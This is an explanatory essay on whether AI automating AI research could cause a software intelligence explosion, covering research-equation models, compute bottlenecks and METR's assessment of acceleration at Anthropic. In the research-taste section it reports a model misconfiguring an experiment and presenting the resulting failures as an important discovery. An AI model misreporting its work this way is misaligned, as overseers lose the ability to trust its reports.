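Current models also need far more training data than people do. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would hear about 200 million by age 18, which is tens of thousands of times fewer. LeCun disputes that this shows models are wasteful, because a small child also takes in an enormous amount of information through the eyes. He thinks the solution is to train models on video and other records of the physical world.

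A trained model can need less experience than a person to learn a new game. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on that measure. So models are inefficient mainly in how they acquire general knowledge, and much less in how they apply it to a new game. A method that let them acquire that knowledge from far less data would leave the largest overhang.

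Some researchers are looking for a method like this with very small models. *ARC Prize 2025* described networks with seven million adjustable numbers that performed competitively on ARC puzzles without prior training on text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, later trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model solved 44% of the puzzles in the original 2019 test, more than many large language models, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

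Ideas that anyone can try so cheaply could leave a large overhang. But nobody has shown that these small networks can learn anything as broad as language, and their 7% is far below the 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2.

Others are counting much more on new methods. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and LeCun left Meta to start a company that would build AI around learned models of the physical world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and expects human-level AI to come from a completely different method, closer to the way the brain learns.

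### Judging which research is worth doing

The last ability matters most for removing the other limits, because an AI that chose good research problems could look for the missing methods itself. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a test of this ability on the organization's own work. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had done. The agents failed all three, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

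Epoch AI repeated the exercise in October with six models and 11 tasks, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warned that the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the score does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. None of the output would have been acceptable from an employee without revision.

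In one experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model answered. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. A competent researcher would have been suspicious of so many empty answers and checked the settings.

The next round, in November, brought a large improvement, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious handicap for an agent meant to improve by checking itself. Two Claude models did analyse a data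 centre as well as Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

AI systems do better on narrower tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they can in some situations predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next step is worth taking. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Choosing the better of two proposals is easier than noticing that the question is wrong or that a surprising result comes from a faulty setup.

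It is also easier to train a model to predict which of two experiments will succeed than to choose a new line of research. A company can reward a model for correctly guessing which of two past experiments succeeded, but it may take years to find out whether a new line of research was worth starting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures once models learned to reason at length. All three were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

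## Would more research effort, from people or from AI, remove the limits faster?

More research effort would probably remove the software limits sooner, but ten times as many people would not do the work ten times as fast. AI could make a bigger difference, because better software lets the same computers do more research, which improves the software again. Whether that loop speeds up or slows to a stop depends mainly on how quickly good ideas run out. A shortage of compute for experiments, or research steps that have to be done one after another, could also stop it.

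### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues use it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β.

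The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is at most 1 in Jones's model. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32%.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. The best-known evidence that ideas do get harder to find is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry spent far more on labour and equipment as the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. The productivity of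 drug research fell further, from more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

### Ten thousand people for one year

Sandberg doubts that ten thousand people working for one year would beat a thousand working for ten, and the equation can be used to test this. Both teams put in 10,000 person-years, so they differ only in how many people work at once. If β is ignored for simplicity, so that progress depends on effort alone, the small team achieves 10 × 1,000^λ and the large team 10,000^λ. With an illustrative λ of 0.4, these come to about 158 and 40, so the small team achieves about four times as much.

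Sandberg is right whenever λ is below 1, but that doesn't make a crash programme useless. Suppose the small team would need ten years to reach some goal:

| λ | What 10,000 people achieve in one year, compared with 1,000 people in ten | Time 10,000 people need to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 times as much | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.25 times as much | 4 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 times as much | 2.5 years |
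| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.4 | 2.5 times as much | 5 months |

The times in the last column are the same for any β, because both teams have to find the same ideas. At a λ of 0.4, the large team uses 40,000 person-years to do what the small team does with 10,000, but it finishes six years sooner. A government or company that badly wanted the missing software might think the extra labor worthwhile.

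However, the equation models progress as smooth. If each discovery depends on the one before it, adding researchers stops helping past a certain point.

### When AI does the research

Once AI can do all the work of AI research, effort no longer depends on how many people a company can hire. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software quality, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the equation becomes

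dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, it rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, ideas run out faster than new AI researchers arrive, and progress slows down. The usual way to write this condition is

r = λ/β > 1,

where *r* stands for the returns to research effort.

Researchers can estimate *r* before any AI takes over. When effort grows steadily and progress neither speeds up nor slows down, E^λ / A^β stays constant, which means that software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. The same calculation works for other technologies. In the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, Moore's law delivered about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings. That gives an *r* of about 5. So ideas about chips did get harder to find, but far too slowly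 to stop a feedback loop of this kind. (The effort in that case includes money for equipment, which AI researchers could not replace just by thinking.)

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simpler illustration. Imagine that a computer has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. The computer then has room for two AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers. Everything depends on how many more:

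| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Time | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, *r* is about 0.6 and progress fizzles out. If it rises by 50%, *r* is about 1.7, and the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

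### How fast would it go?

Chan and colleagues worked through an example with real estimates. They took averages from a 2025 study in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had measured progress in three areas of AI research. The averages were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *r* is about 1.39. The steps are:

1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31.
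2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For progress to become ten times as fast, software must double about 8.5 times, since log₂(10)/0.39 is about 8.5.
4. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, which is about 17.

After those 17 months, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today. The example starts from today's pace, with no jump when AI takes over from people, so all the acceleration comes from the feedback loop.

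The estimates are much less certain than the arithmetic. Ho and Whitfill's central values for *r* ran from 1.2 to 1.9 in the three areas, but the 90% credible intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. (A 90% credible interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions.) Only the third interval lies wholly above 1. The other two include values below 1, which would mean a fizzle.

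The estimate of λ is also hard to believe. If λ were really 1.40, ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, and Sandberg's ten thousand people would achieve two and a half times as much in one year as a thousand people in ten. That would be the opposite of a serial bottleneck, and it seems implausible for any research field. The estimate is probably too high because the number of researchers grew at the same time as their computing power, so some of the gains attributed to people came from bigger machines. Chan and colleagues make the same point about *r*, which they think would be lower if compute stopped growing. Some of the measured gains also came from methods that help only at large scale.

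Lowering λ makes the acceleration much more gradual, even if *r* stays the same. With *r* at 1.39 and λ at 0.4, β has to be 0.29, and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 76%. The pace would still become ten times as fast, but only after about four and a half years and 30 doublings, a billionfold improvement in software. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates at all, while λ strongly affects how suddenly it accelerates. Someone who shares Sandberg's view of research can accept that the feedback loop would work and still expect it to be slow.

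Forethought tried to correct *r* for several known distortions, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The starting point was an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition. The corrections were:

- Better training efficiency also makes AI researchers cleverer, not just more numerous. This doubles *r* to 2.8.
- The estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning. Including them raises *r* to about 4.
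- Compute for experiments would no longer grow, which lowers *r* to about 3.
- Researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware has offered them, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Returns will probably have worsened by 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

The final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Each correction is a rough guess, and any of the larger ones could change the forecast. Without the doubling for cleverer researchers, for instance, the central estimate would be 0.6, which means progress would be expected to slow down. That doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

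The estimates of *r* could also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, AI that gets cleverer as it grows in number would contribute more to research than the increase in number alone would.

### Would compute for experiments run out?

In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, so each researcher gets a smaller share of the chips for experiments. Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula that combines two inputs:

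R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

*K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *R* is the pace of progress, all starting at 1. The number ρ says how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, then with *K* fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are and however clever they may be. Tom Davidson worked out the consequences in a 2025 note for Forethought:

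| ρ | Fastest possible progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4. If the same value held for AI research, unlimited labour would make progress only six times as fast.

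Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship in AI research. They gathered 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers can probably replace each other fairly well. They measure this with σ, the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling.

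The first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1, so compute would not impose a ceiling and the condition for an explosion would again be λ > β. Whitfill and Wu also ran the calculation assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though a single computation costs less. On that assumption σ was −0.10, a negative value that the theory doesn't allow but that is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI.

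Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated compute prices. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

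Davidson had answered the argument about large experiments a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their results. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run had fallen. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it had not. Davidson also argued that researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which need less compute as software improves.

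Progress over the past ten years is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but many of the gains in that period may have come from using existing ideas at larger scale. If so, progress could have continued even though researchers were running fewer large experiments. With the amount of hardware fixed, those gains would run out, and further progress would depend on how well AI researchers could learn from small experiments, which is still unclear.

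Davidson thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling below tenfold seemed implausible. Clever researchers with almost unlimited time could stop bad experiments early, remove waste from every part of the system and choose much better ideas to test. Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

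Hardware would not stay fixed. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds the rest of the economy to the feedback loop, so that AI also helps to design chips and produce the income that pays for them. In their calculation, growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. But the 13% figure assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest, and Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important. Building chip factories also takes years, so this larger loop could more easily prolong an explosion than start one within weeks.

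### How many researchers can work at once?

The research equation puts no upper limit on how much parallel work can speed up progress. With λ at 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 32%, whether from a million to two million or from a trillion to two trillion. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for Epoch AI. No number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

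Trammell therefore proposes that useful effort is equal to the smaller of two quantities. One is the number of researchers, and the other is the number that existing methods can keep usefully busy at the same time. Better methods raise the second number. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, for example, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. This gives three possible outcomes once AI does the research:

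- If the methods improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the condition *r* > 1 still works as before.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI research speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

This is a more precise version of Sandberg's serial bottleneck. We can't tell from past data which of these outcomes to expect, because companies have seldom had more researchers than they could find work for, and so have rarely reached the limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

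AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to train AIs to think in more varied ways, but at present a team of copies is less varied than a team of people.

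Faster thinking avoids part of the problem. In Forethought's speed model, 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, and labour and compute each account for half of research input. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast, but neither shortens a long training run.

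In a note on a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote, METR listed things that might make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. It did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A forecast that includes the obstacles

Forethought's speed model includes several of these obstacles at once. It holds compute fixed, sets λ at 0.6 to account for duplicated work, and sets β at 0.25. Labour makes up only half of research input, so its effective exponent is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2. At first, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration than in Chan and colleagues' example, where the figure is 76%.

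Most of the acceleration comes instead from the moment when AI takes over the research. Forethought assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a central value of 8. That range draws on surveys of AI researchers and on the calculation that gave a factor of 15. If weaker AI systems have already found the easy improvements by then, the jump will be smaller.

The speed model also sets a limit on how efficient software can get. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, software could become about 10,000 times as efficient by matching the brain. Forethought thought software could improve well beyond that, because the brain has to fit inside a skull and learn from one person's experience. It estimated the total room for improvement at between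 6 and 16 factors of ten. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls towards zero and progress slows.

After many simulations with different values, Forethought gave these forecasts for the period after AI takes over AI research:

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
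| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought had little confidence in the exact numbers, which depend heavily on guesswork. The estimates still suggest that a sharp change within months is a serious possibility even if compute stays fixed. They also suggest that the most extreme versions need something more, such as a completely new method.

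### Why progress cannot reach infinity

In Chan and colleagues' example, the first nine doublings take 17 months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many more would fit into the next seven weeks. On a graph, the curve would approach a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, and Ord explains where the equation fails long before that.

In the equation, improvement is continuous, as if each new idea immediately made the AI researchers better. Real improvement comes in rounds, in which the AIs design a better system, train it, and put it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If every round takes equally long, only a limited number fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement in a year may be enormous but can't be infinite.

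Ord proves that a vertical asymptote needs the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains from all the rounds to add up to infinity. Solomonoff's picture of computers that design faster computers meets both conditions. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers inside the faster machines need only one year for the next, then half a year, and the total approaches four years. But rounds that shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the original length don't shrink fast enough, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. The size of the gains matters surprisingly little, since even gigantic gains can't produce an asymptote unless the rounds shrink quickly enough, in which case adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

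Ord also uses *r*, but for the whole exponent in dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), so Ord's *r* is 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both versions are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1. With Forethought's effective values of 0.3 and 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 but Ord's *r* is only 1.05.

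A minimum length for each round of improvement slows the explosion without preventing it. Suppose the AIs in Chan and colleagues' example could put their improvements to work only once every three months, about the length of a long training run. By a rough calculation, progress would become ten times as fast after a little over two years instead of 17 months. Some rounds are much shorter, since an AI can rewrite the tools around itself in minutes, but Ord expects the gains from such quick changes to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

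Ord thinks progress could plausibly start at the steady pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over and each round of research gets shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a new and much faster steady rate, and it would eventually level off as software nears its limits. This pattern doesn't make the change safe or slow. Ord warns that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

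### Can the acceleration last?

Thorstad doubts that growth could stay so fast for so long. An intelligence explosion, as Thorstad describes it, would have to continue until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is an extraordinary claim and needs equally strong evidence. Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them.
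- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits get in the way, as chip designers are finding now that parts of a transistor are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes.

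The research equation already includes the first of these, in β. Bottlenecks do limit an explosion, but the limit in Thorstad's example is a tenfold speed-up, which is as much as Chan and colleagues' example reaches after 17 months. A process could reach that limit and still be sharp. Physical limits exist, but they matter only if software is already close to them, and nobody knows how close it is.

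The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord points out that one could describe the same record as either linear or exponential progress. Anyone who measures an intelligence explosion by training efficiency faces the same problem, and has to explain what a doubling of efficiency means for what an AI can do.

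Chalmers had supported the idea of an explosion with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than an average person but designed something far more important, the computer. Thorstad's most important objection is that a single case from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries have not yet been made, is very little evidence about later growth. Rapid growth often stops. For example, a famous calculation in 1960 found that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it had.

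Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth will run away depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop, so today's *r* is only limited evidence, whether it is above or below 1. Tracking how *r* changes over time and how short the rounds are getting would also help in estimating how long an acceleration could last.

How long it has to last depends on the prediction. In Chan and colleagues' example, software has to become about 370 times as efficient to make progress ten times as fast. It would improve that much in a little over three years anyway at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. But during the years that estimate covers, developers also had more chips and more researchers every year, and nobody has yet seen software improve 370-fold while the number of chips stayed the same.

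## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

AI is probably already speeding up its own improvement. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now does part of the research. But Anthropic has withheld most of that evidence, Google DeepMind reported no such speed-up, and the measurements mainly cover tasks with clear answers.

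### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The records covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

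METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the exact figure, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. (Other accounts describe the comparison period more loosely. AP (2026), for example, compared the present pace with that of "a year ago".)

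The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on which models METR included and which lines it fitted to their scores. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and newer internal models raised it to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic's largest models changed from the Opus family to the Mythos family. The scores still rose faster after the jump, but by less than METR's main estimate:

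| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos, followed by a steeper line | 1.63 times |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure is lower with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. All the estimates in the table are above 1, but a 10% acceleration would be a very different finding from a doubling.

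METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

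### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

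A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

METR disclosed limits to its independence in its report. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

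METR's access exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates of the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. The unpublished version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described a higher figure as plausible. Brinsa reported that METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

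### Was it AI, or a new way of training?

The pace of AI progress can double without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's tests found that progress clearly accelerated across the industry in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The measures that sped up included Epoch's capabilities index and the length of tasks that models can complete. AI agents were still poor at programming in 2024, so they can hardly have caused the acceleration. The likely cause was the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

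The blogger nostalgebraist used this history to challenge METR's explanation in a LessWrong thread dating from 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The 2024 break was in OpenAI's results, and Anthropic's models showed no speed-up at the time. Anthropic's progress suddenly became about twice as fast in late 2025 and then stayed roughly steady, much as OpenAI's had. So each company had sped up once, and the best models were not improving four times as fast as they had before 2024. Perhaps Anthropic had simply learned to use large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

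This explanation fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after its 2024 break, so a lasting speed-up alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are in the redacted evidence.

The public version of the report contains a few hints in both directions. Two of the eleven researchers it quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. On the other hand, reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it cannot explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen so much faster since February 2026. This suggests that at least one developer has sped up for another reason, though bigger training runs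 could be part of it.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

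1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the acceleration, so it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two are equally important, software progress depends on the square root of labour. The equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour is then necessary.
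3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

The first two steps can be written as formulas. Let *p* be the factor by which overall progress has sped up, *s* the share of earlier progress that came from software, and *a* the weight of labour in research, with compute for experiments making up the rest. Then

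software speed-up *m* = 1 + (*p* − 1)/*s*  and  labour increase = *m*^(1/*a*).

Each row of the following table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they are in the first row:

| Assumption | Software speed-up | Labour increase |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has doubled, software supplied half of earlier progress, and labour has half the weight in research | 3 times | 9 times |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
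| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| Software supplied nine tenths of earlier progress | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| Software supplied a fifth of earlier progress | 6 times | 36 times |
| Labour has two thirds of the weight | 3 times | 5.2 times |
| Labour has one third of the weight | 3 times | 27 times |

The answer ranges from about 3 to 36, even before the third step. The two extreme values for software's share are plausible, since they come from the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimates. But if AI caused the acceleration, the increase in labour is larger than the overall speed-up in every row, so that part of Cotra's conclusion is much more secure than the figure of ten.

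Cotra's second step also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. If compute were a hard enough bottleneck, it couldn't. With a ρ of −1 in the formula that sets a ceiling on progress, researchers could at most double the pace of software progress, however much labour was added, so a threefold speed-up would be impossible. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not a compute shortage that starts to matter somewhat later.

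That inference holds only if compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli has argued that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic had three times as much compute for experiments as the old trend implied, the estimated increase in labour would be 3-fold instead of 9-fold, because the two inputs have equal weight.

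The third step could raise the estimate far above ten. Suppose that software had improved three times as fast as before for six months. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would now be about six times as efficient as without the speed-up. With an illustrative β of 0.5 in the research equation, the same research effort would then bring progress only about 40% as fast. Labour would have to increase another sixfold to compensate, making the total increase about 54-fold. Cotra's figure of ten therefore implies either that AI's large contribution is very recent or that good ideas are running out slowly.

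As a check, Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the benefit of their internal models at about 12 times. However, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical participant thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) had also given little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and such answers are rarely well calibrated. The figures of 10 and 12 may be close only by coincidence.

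Cotra's tenfold increase is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed outside, rather than as if each researcher had nine assistants. Cotra doubted that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic the same speed-up, which is close to Sandberg's view of extra researchers.

### Code, tasks and tokens

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much faster progress has become. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic's staff contributed in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

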